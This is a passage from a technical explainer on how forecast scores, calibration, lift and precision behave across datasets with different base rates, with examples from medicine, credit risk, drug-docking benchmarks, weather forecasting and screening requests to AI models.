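The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when f equals p. For a true risk of 10%, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.09, while forecasts of 0% and 20% both have 0.10. The expected logarithmic score, −p·ln f − (1 − p)·ln(1 − f), also has its minimum at f = p. (Its slope is zero where p/f equals (1 − p)/(1 − f).)

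The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how they treat inexact forecasts. *The problem with the Brier score* objects that the Brier score can rate a forecast of zero better than a nonzero forecast for an event that happens one time in ten. By the formula, zero gets a better expected score than any constant forecast more than twice the true probability. For an event with a risk of 0.1%, a forecaster who gives 0.3% therefore gets a worse expected Brier score than one who gives 0%. The logarithmic score reverses this order, because its penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite if the event ever happens.

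That objection is strong when an event is both rare and catastrophic. The two forecasts would lead to different decisions only for someone whose threshold for acting is below 0.3%, such as an operator who would shut down a plant over a risk of one in a thousand. For a marketer with a threshold of 5%, the forecasts are equally good, so the tiny difference in their Brier scores is about right.

### Skill scores also depend on the base rate

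Raw Brier scores are not comparable across datasets with different base rates. A forecaster who predicts the base rate π for every case has an expected score of π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when half the cases are positive and about 0.001 when 0.1% are. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) notes that even the score of perfect predictions depends entirely on how risk is distributed in the population.

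Forecasters therefore divide by the constant forecast's score, much as others divide precision by the base rate. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) defines the Brier skill score in this way:

Brier skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / Brier score of always forecasting π)

Zero means no better than the constant forecast, and 1 means perfect. A logarithmic skill score works in the same way.

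Now let classifier A forecast probabilities. It has only two groups of cases, flagged and unflagged, and gives every case in a group the true share of positives in that group. The forecasts are then perfectly calibrated at every base rate:

| Base rate | Lift | Brier score, constant forecast | Brier score, A | Brier skill | Logarithmic skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 | 0.250 | 0.088 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
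| 10% | 8.99 | 0.090 | 0.028 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 44.7 | 0.0099 | 0.0064 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 0.1% | 74.1 | 0.00100 | 0.00094 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

As the base rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, A's lift rises eightfold while its Brier skill falls from 0.69 to 0.06. The classifier has not changed, and its forecasts are equally well calibrated in every row. But at a base rate of 0.1%, the calibrated forecast for a flagged case is only 7.4%. If the event then happens, the squared error is 0.86, hardly better than the constant forecast's 0.998. High Brier skill requires forecasts close to 100% for most of the events, and evidence is almost never strong enough to justify such forecasts when the base rate is 0.1%.

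Brier skill can therefore rank classifiers wrongly across datasets, though its error runs in the opposite direction to lift's. The weaker classifier B has a Brier skill of 0.46 at a base rate of 10%, higher than A's 0.35 at 1%. Logarithmic skill falls more slowly as the base rate drops, but it can also rank classifiers wrongly.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) calls the constant forecast's score a valid divisor because the base rate is the only property of the data that affects it. This is a good reason to divide by it within one dataset, where the skill score is the share of avoidable loss that the model removes. But fixing the ends of the scale at 0 and 1 does not make the values in between comparable across datasets, as we saw with Zimek's adjusted score for AUPRC.

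The familiar fix is to use the odds rule to move every forecast to a common reference base rate, reweight the positives and negatives to match that rate, and then calculate the skill score. With a reference rate of 1%, A would score 0.35 whichever dataset was used.

### Calibration is easy to achieve without skill

A forecaster who gives every case the base rate is perfectly calibrated. If 1% of clients leave a bank each month and every client's forecast is 1%, the forecasts match how often clients leave. But the bank can't use them to choose which clients to call. The forecasts have an AUROC of 0.5, a lift of 1 and skill scores of zero.

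This is why a claim of good calibration needs a second measure showing how well the forecasts separate positives from negatives. The Brier score reflects both qualities, and *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that it can therefore support only relative judgements of calibration. A poor score could come from badly calibrated forecasts or from well-calibrated ones that carry little information.

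Calibration is also hard to verify for rare events. Among 10,000 cases with a forecast of 0.1%, about ten events should occur, but luck alone could easily produce six or fourteen. Sutariya and Petersen point out that the most common summary, the expected calibration error, also changes with the number of test cases even if the calibration does not. This can make a model look less well calibrated for a small group of patients than for a large one, so their software offers a version that corrects for the bias.

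### A framework for extreme risks

Some researchers have looked for scores that remain usable when events are far rarer than 1%. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, proposes

score = TPR / (α·FPR + 1 − α)

where α, between 0 and 1, expresses how much an institution minds false alarms. The formula contains no base rate. With α near 0, the score is simply recall, and with α near 1, it approaches the likelihood ratio. Nikolopoulos presents it as a way to set alarm thresholds, to be used alongside the Brier or logarithmic score.

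Nikolopoulos mainly tested whether the best threshold stays the same as events become rarer. The simulations drew forecasts for positives and negatives from fixed distributions, at base rates from 1% down to one in a million, and repeated each setting 2,000 times. In the harder of the two simulations, the threshold that maximised F1 ranged from 0.55 to 0.99. With α at 0.5, the threshold that maximised the new score averaged 0.39 and varied much less.

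A second test used real consumer loans. Of 45,000 borrowers in the test set, 6.6% defaulted. Nikolopoulos removed defaulters at random to create base rates as low as 0.1%. The best threshold for F1 ranged from 16% to 71%. For the new score, it averaged between 1% and 4%, depending on α.

A stable threshold is of doubtful value here. Removing defaulters lowered the base rate but left the model's forecasts unchanged, so the forecasts were no longer calibrated. If a lender considers a missed default 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cost rule gives a threshold of 4.8% true risk. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds rule implies that an uncorrected forecast reaches that risk only at 78%, so this lender needs the threshold on uncorrected forecasts to rise sharply.

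Nikolopoulos anticipates the objection, arguing that in many high-stakes settings missing an event becomes worse as the event becomes rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/π. For the threshold to stay at 4.8% in the loan data, a missed default would have to be about 1,400 times as bad as a false alarm at the lower base rate, compared with 20 times at the original one. A regulator watching for the collapse of a major bank might accept a ratio like that, but an ordinary unpaid loan costs the lender about the same however many other borrowers default.

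Like the likelihood ratio, the score can be compared across datasets, but it depends heavily on α. At α = 0.5, the highest value in the simulations, A scores 1.58 and B scores 1.52, although B raises five times as many false alarms. At α = 0.99, A scores 40 and B scores 13.

The paper also argues that AUROC approaches 1 as events become rarer and so stops distinguishing between models. This does not follow from its simulations. The distribution of forecasts for positives did not change with the base rate, nor did the distribution for negatives, so the expected AUROC stayed the same.

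### Estimating the probability of a rare output

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study a case where the goal is to estimate the probability itself. A language model may produce a particular harmful output on only one input in a hundred million, which is too rare to find by sampling but likely to happen eventually if enough people use the model. They test estimation methods on a harmless substitute, the probability that a small language model given random input will output one particular token (a word or fragment of a word) next.

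The test covered three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight types of random input. Earlier researchers had found the true probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. Parulekar and Liu picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

The Brier score's squared error would be a poor measure at this scale. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of one in 100,000 has 81 times the squared error of an estimate of zero. Earlier researchers used the Itakura–Saito loss, which measures relative error but is infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu designed a proper scoring rule that avoids both problems. It adds up a penalty over all the probabilities between the estimate and the truth, with more weight on smaller ones, and a small constant keeps the total finite when the estimate is zero.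 A further weight makes a tenfold error count about the same whether the true probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

A setting, again called α, controls how large the penalty for underestimating a risk is relative to overestimating it. At 1.5, estimates ten times too low and ten times too high get about the same penalty. At 2, the low estimate's penalty is nearly five times the high estimate's.

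Two of the four methods search for inputs that trigger the token. For the rarest tokens, they often found none and returned an estimate of zero. The other two work on the model's internal activity. QLD splits each recorded pattern of activity into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which produces a huge number of artificial patterns to check. Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS, approaches the rare event through a series of easier steps. For example, six steps that each have a probability of one in ten give a combined probability of one in a million.

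The best method depended on the scoring rule. With α at 1.5, GA-AMLS had the best score on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α at 2, QLD beat GA-AMLS, because QLD tends to overestimate and the score penalized underestimates much more. Parulekar and Liu conclude that a safety audit might prefer QLD's higher estimates, while someone worried about false alarms might prefer GA-AMLS.

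The true values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured probability has a standard error of nearly half its value. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the inputs were random tokens instead of real conversations, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for the systems that motivate the work.

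### A filter for harmful requests

AI companies also face rare events on the input side, when they screen users' messages for dangerous requests. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Both figures are assumptions for the sake of the example, as are the base rates below. For every million requests, the filter would produce these results:

| Assumed share of harmful requests | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision | Lift |
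|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 475,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 65.7% | 66 |
| 0.1% | 950 | 4,995 | 16.0% | 160 |
| 0.01% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% | 186 |

Neither the 99.5% precision in the first row nor the lift of 186 in the last is enough for a company to decide whether to block everything the filter flags.

The threshold rule depends on how bad it is to let a harmful request through compared with refusing a harmless one. When 1% of requests are harmful, blocking every flagged request is worthwhile if letting a harmful one through is at least about half as bad as refusing a harmless one. At 0.1%, letting a harmful one through has to be at least 5 times as bad, and at 0.01%, at least 53 times. A company might well decide that 53 times is reasonable for requests about biological weapons but not for requests about picking locks.

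If the filter gave calibrated probabilities instead of a yes or no, the company could treat flagged requests differently depending on their risk. At a base rate of 0.01%, the average flagged request has a 1.9% chance of being harmful, but some might have a 60% chance and most well below 1%. The company could block the high-risk requests and send the others to a slower, more careful check. If the share of harmful requests later doubled, the company could update the probabilities with the odds rule and keep the same thresholds.

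## What else can make scores from different datasets incomparable?

Adjusted precision and the odds rule assume that datasets differ only in their share of positives. But the positives in one dataset may also be easier to recognise, or its negatives harder to reject. TPR and FPR then differ too, and no formula based on the base rate can correct for that. Scores can also differ by chance, or because of how researchers combine results from several datasets.

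### Sicker patients and healthier controls

Medical researchers call a change in a test's error rates from one group of people to another a "spectrum effect". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases are a matter of degree and tests make most of their mistakes on people close to the line between healthy and ill. A pregnancy test would appear more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either definitely pregnant or very probably not, than in the wider community, where some are in the first days of pregnancy.

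They give a hypothetical example of a family doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection and finds two studies of it. One compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic. The other tested the general population. Lift and adjusted precision follow from the published rates:

| | Hospital study | General-population study |
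|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 10% |
| TPR | 97% | 72% |
| FPR | 3% | 8% |
| Lift | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Precision adjusted to a 10% base rate | 78% | 50% |

Lift is higher in the general population, although the test makes more mistakes there. Adjusted precision puts the two results in the right order, but it would still mislead the doctor. About 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, so the doctor would expect from the hospital study that 78% of positive results will be correct, but the true figure is probably nearer 50%. The adjustment changes only the proportions of infected and uninfected people, so it doesn't account for the differences between severe and mild infections, or between orthopaedic patients and people who have a cough.

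The error can go the other way. Usher-Smith and colleagues also simulated a disease that doctors diagnose when a measurement passes a fixed value, and made the disease rarer by lowering the population's average measurement. TPR fell because more of the remaining cases were borderline. But FPR fell too, because most healthy people were now far from the cut-off, and the likelihood ratio rose by as much as tenfold over the range they tried. Adjusting a hospital result to a lower base rate would then underestimate the test's precision.

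Real tests show similar patterns. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose. If classifier B from the earlier tables (TPR 0.80, FPR 0.05) lost even 0.1 points of specificity for each point of prevalence, its FPR would rise from 5% to 9% between base rates of 10% and 50%, and its likelihood ratio would fall from 16 to 8.9.

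The likelihood ratio can vary this much even within one clinic. In another study they cite, an exercise test for coronary artery disease had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in patients with a systolic blood pressure of 140 or below and 3.8 in those with higher pressure. At a base rate of 10%, those ratios give precisions of 65% and 30%.

### Easier negatives

In the antibody data that Richardson and colleagues used, adding easy negatives raised AUROC but left AUPRC unchanged. Easy negatives also raise the likelihood ratio and adjusted precision. Suppose researchers test B on 1,000 positives and 9,000 negatives, and it gets 800 hits and 450 false alarms. They then add another 9,000 negatives that look so unlike the positives that B flags none of them. B's precision stays at 64%, but its FPR halves, its likelihood ratio doubles from 16 to 32, and its lift rises from 6.4 to 12.2. Its precision adjusted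 to a 1% base rate rises from 13.9% to 24.4%.

Here the measures that are supposed to be comparable across datasets all change, while raw precision stays the same. Both likelihood ratios are valid. The better estimate is 32 if B will be used on data with many easy negatives, and 16 if someone else will already have removed them. The ratios are comparable only between datasets that contain the same kinds of negatives.

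### Errors in the labels

Labeling errors can make a classifier's performance appear to differ between datasets. If the people who label a dataset overlook some positives, the classifier's correct flags on those cases count as false alarms. If they label some negatives as positives, the ones the classifier correctly leaves unflagged count as misses.

The effect of either mistake depends on the base rate. The table shows the likelihood ratio that researchers would measure for classifier A (TPR 0.80, FPR 0.01), assuming that the labelling errors are unrelated to A's own:

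| True base rate | Correct labels | 20% of positives overlooked | 0.1% of negatives labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 29 | 79 |
| 1% | 80 | 69 | 73 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 79 | 41 |

Even if two datasets have the same labelling error rates, the measured likelihood ratio can vary with the base rate. Overlooked positives distort it most when the event is common, because A flags most of them and they outnumber its few real false alarms. Mislabelled negatives distort it most when the event is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, mislabelling one negative in a thousand as positive adds about as many incorrect positives as there are real ones, so A appears to miss 60% of the events instead of 20%.

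### A benchmark on which the enrichment disappeared

Drug screening shows how much these differences can matter. The Bayes enrichment factor removes the effect of a benchmark's share of active compounds, and by that measure the docking program Vina had a median enrichment of 7.7 in the top 1% of compounds on DUD-E. Brocidiacono and colleagues also built a benchmark of their own, BayesBind, with 25 protein targets in two groups. They combined the known binders for each protein with 1,000 random compounds and tested three popular programs. These are the median Bayes enrichments:

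| Program | Top 1%, 14 validation targets | Top 1%, 11 test targets | Best cutoff, validation | Best cutoff, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glide | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| GNINA | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Vina | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Random guessing has an enrichment of about 1 in the top 1%. Its enrichment at the best cutoff would be higher, because selecting every compound gives exactly 1 and a smaller selection can score higher by chance. Vina's median enrichment at the best cutoff was 32 on DUD-E, about ten times its value on BayesBind. The highest enrichment any of the three programs achieved on a single BayesBind protein was 50, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 100.

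Brocidiacono and colleagues suggest two explanations, which correspond closely to sicker patients and easier negatives. DUD-E favours the tightest-binding compounds. For well-studied proteins, it sometimes requires binding at a concentration of 3 nanomolar, whereas BayesBind accepts compounds that need 10 micromolar, over 3,000 times as much. The researchers argue that weak binders are the realistic target, because laboratory screens of random compounds almost never find tight binders.

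The other explanation is that the two datasets choose their negatives differently. DUD-E takes its active compounds from one database and its decoys from another, and a machine-learning model can exploit subtle chemical differences between the two. BayesBind takes its actives and its random compounds from the same source. Every compound in that source is known to act on at least one protein, so the random ones may include many that bind to proteins indiscriminately, and those would be harder to reject.

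These are hypotheses, and we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributes. Vina's enrichment also collapsed, even though Vina is a conventional scoring method and not a neural network that could have learned a database's quirks. This perhaps supports the first explanation, although decoys can be easy for a conventional method too.

Researchers have known about the bias in DUD-E for some time. *BindCLIP* (2026), which presents a new screening model, describes LIT-PCBA as a more challenging benchmark designed to reduce this bias. The choice of proteins also affects scores. *Look mom, no experimental data! Learning to score protein-ligand interactions from simulations* (2025) uses the Bayes enrichment factor as its main measure, and cautions that none of its targets is especially new, so traditional methods probably already work adequately on them.

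Scores from two datasets are also hard to compare if one dataset overlaps more with the model's training data. On BayesBind, a simple nearest-neighbour method, which looks up the most similar proteins and compounds in its training set, beat every other program. Its median enrichment at the best cutoff was 34 on the validation targets and 11 on the test targets, and it reached 233 on one protein. Brocidiacono and colleagues had tried to keep similar proteins out of the training set, but they concluded that a few had slipped through and that a single close match can raise the score enormously.

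### How small numbers limit the comparison

Even when two datasets contain the same kinds of cases, their TPR and FPR are estimates. A classifier that finds 8 of 10 positives has an estimated TPR of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 97%. If it finds 80 of 100, the interval is about 71% to 87%.

For a strong classifier, the uncertainty in FPR usually matters more. Suppose a classifier with a TPR of 80% raises no false alarms on 10,000 negatives. Its measured precision is 100% and its measured likelihood ratio is infinite. But a classifier with a true FPR of 0.03% would get this result about one time in twenty, and at a base rate of 0.01%, its precision would be only 21%.

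Brabec and colleagues prove a limit on how far such errors can affect precision. They express the margin of error for each rate as a fraction of the rate itself, so a TPR of 60% ± 6 points and an FPR of 0.1% ± 0.01 points both have a relative margin of 10%. Whatever the base rate, the gap between the lowest and highest precision consistent with the two margins is at most the larger relative margin. In this example, the gap is at most 10 percentage points.

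If the margin for FPR is 0.05 points instead, the limit rises to 50 percentage points. The actual widest gap in that example is 31 points, at a base rate of about 0.145%, where precision could be anywhere from 34% to 66%. If both margins are 95% confidence intervals, the range for precision holds with at least 90% confidence, because both rates have to fall within their intervals.

#### The argument against a realistic test set

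The agama experiment by Brabec and colleagues showed how noisy results become when researchers discard cases to reach a chosen base rate. Reaching a 1% base rate meant discarding about 45,000 of the 50,000 images. With an FPR of 0.1%, there would be about 50 false alarms in the full collection and about five in the reduced one. Chance typically changes a count of 50 by about 14% and a count of five by about 45%. Siblini and colleagues point out that a random draw may also remove more hard cases than easy ones, or the reverse.

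Brabec and colleagues would choose a test set that measures both TPR and FPR precisely, whatever its base rate, and then calculate precision for the population of interest. A realistic test set of 10,000 cases with a base rate of 0.1% has only 10 positives, which gives the wide interval for TPR above. A set with 1,000 positives and 9,000 negatives narrows the interval for a TPR of 80% to between 77% and 82%, and measures FPR almost as well as before.

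This advice is sound as long as the extra positives resemble those in the population where the classifier will be used. The easiest place to find more rare cases may be a specialist clinic like the one in the hypothetical infection study. A small sample of typical patients could then be more useful than a large sample of unusually ill ones.

#### How well random guesses can score

Hermary and colleagues measured how far luck alone can raise a score. They scored 100 sets of random predictions at base rates from 1% to 99%. The average AUROC was 0.5 throughout, but the runs that scored above 0.5 exceeded it by an average of up to 0.25. Random predictions could therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.75 in a single lucky run. AUPRC rose above its baseline by up to about 0.10, while the F1 score and the Matthews correlation coefficient typically stayed within 0.05 of theirs.

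The finding probably reflects a problem with tiny test sets more than with AUROC, since a test set with one positive would produce an excess of exactly 0.25. In a random ranking, that positive is equally likely to land anywhere, so AUROC is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the values above 0.5 average 0.75. With 10 positives among 1,000 cases, the runs that score above 0.5 would average about 0.57, and with 100 among 10,000, about 0.52.

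Dividing by the base rate makes small gains from luck look much larger. If 1% of cases are positive, a lucky gain of 0.02 in AUPRC raises the AUPRC ratio of a method that guesses at random from 1 to 3. Testing several methods makes a lucky result more likely. In the gene-network data for mouse embryonic stem cells, one correct link added 13 points to the early precision ratio, and a method that guessed would have about a 1 in 13 chance of finding at least one. If nine methods all guessed independently, the chance that at least one would score 13 or more would be about a half.

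### Averaging over datasets

In the link-prediction study, averaging the factor over random gave the most weight to the networks where collaborations were rarest. With more unequal base rates, the effect can be extreme. Suppose researchers test two models, E and F, on one dataset with 50% positives and another with 1%:

| | Lift at 50% | Lift at 1% | Mean lift | Precision at 50% | Precision at 1% |
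|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 1.9 | 40 | 20.95 | 95% | 40% |
| Model F | 1.1 | 42 | 21.55 | 55% | 42% |

F has the higher mean lift, although on the first dataset F is close to guessing and E is close to perfect. Going from guessing to perfect precision adds only one point of lift on the first dataset, the same amount that one percentage point of precision adds on the second. The second dataset is also likely to have fewer positives, which would make its result noisier.

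The geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two lifts) is less easily dominated by one large lift. It is 8.7 for E and 6.8 for F. Base rates can't affect which model has the higher geometric mean, because dividing by them changes both models' means by the same factor. But a single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and zeros are common when there are few positives.

Averaging raw AUPRC has the opposite fault of favouring datasets where positives are common, as in the film database described earlier. Boyd and colleagues recalculated the results of one published program, which had an average AUPRC of 0.733 over six kinds of fact about films. Its score for gender was 0.509, about the same as guessing. With their normalised AUPRC, the gender score fell to 0.325 and the average to 0.680.

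The same problem can arise within one study. In cross-validation, researchers split a dataset into parts, called folds, and test each fold with a model trained on the others. Linked cases, such as the building blocks of one protein, have to stay in the same fold, so the folds can have quite different base rates. Boyd and colleagues would ideally merge the predictions from all the folds and calculate a single score. This works only if the predicted probabilities are calibrated, because otherwise 0.7 from one fold's model may mean something different from 0.7 from another's. Since models are rarely well calibrated, Boyd and colleagues recommend averaging the normalised AUPRC across folds instead.

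### Pooling datasets

Merging folds from a single population is reasonable, but if the merged datasets come from different populations, a predictor can score well just by telling the populations apart.

Suppose one dataset of 1,000 cases has 20% positives, another of the same size has 1%, and a predictor flags every case in the first and none in the second. It has no skill within either dataset, since it treats all the cases in each one alike. But in the pooled data, its precision is 20% and the base rate is 10.5% (210 positives among 2,000 cases), so its lift is 1.9. Its AUROC is 0.75, because it catches 200 of the 210 positives and flags 800 of the 1,790 negatives.

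Adjusting the pooled precision to another base rate would not help, because the pooled TPR and FPR already reflect the predictor's ability to separate the datasets. That ability would be useful if users could not otherwise tell which group a case belonged to, but a hospital that already knows which clinic each patient came from would learn nothing from it.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed that pooling weather forecasts from places with different base rates can inflate a skill score. They imagined two islands where forecasters can do no better than rely on each island's usual range of temperatures. Suppose daily temperatures are random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 on the warm island and −1 on the cold one. The temperature is then above zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. Someone who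 forecasts those two percentages every day has a Brier skill of zero on each island, but 0.47 on the pooled data, because the pooled reference forecast is 50% everywhere.

Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days for each value of α. Skill scores based on the Brier score and AUROC rose as the islands' climates moved apart, and so did the equitable threat score, the formula Gilbert applied to Finley's tornado forecasts in 1884. When the climates were very different, random forecasts got nearly perfect scores. A good forecaster and a mediocre one would also both score close to the maximum, which would hide the real difference between them.

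A second simulation showed that pooling can give one group nearly all the weight. Forecasts had no skill on the first island but were strongly correlated with the weather on the second. When the event was about equally rare on both islands, the pooled equitable threat score was 0.19, roughly halfway between the islands' scores of 0 and 0.42. The researchers then made temperatures on the second island more variable, so that the event happened on 26% of days there. The second island's score rose only to 0.53, but the pooled score rose from 0.19 to 0.50 because that island now supplied more than 98% of the hits.

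The effect was also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of whether more than 5 millimetres of rain would fall in a day in the contiguous United States. The pooled equitable threat score was 0.415. When they divided the country into six categories by how often such rain falls, scored each separately and averaged the results by area, the score was about 0.28, so roughly a third of the apparent skill disappeared.

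They recommend separate scores for places with similar event frequencies, and a weighted average if someone needs a single number. The separate scores are noisy when there is little data. Another option is to redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, such as rainfall in the top tenth of each place's records. This removes the base-rate difference but changes the question. An engineer who needs to know when a drain will overflow cares how many millimetres of rain fall, however unusual that amount is locally.

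Lift can be corrected in a similar way to using a local reference forecast, by calculating the expected number of chance hits within each dataset before adding them up. The predictor above flagged 1,000 cases in a dataset with 20% positives, where 1,000 random flags would have found 200 positives on average. It also found 200, so its lift is 1 instead of 1.9, which is correct for a predictor with no skill in either dataset.
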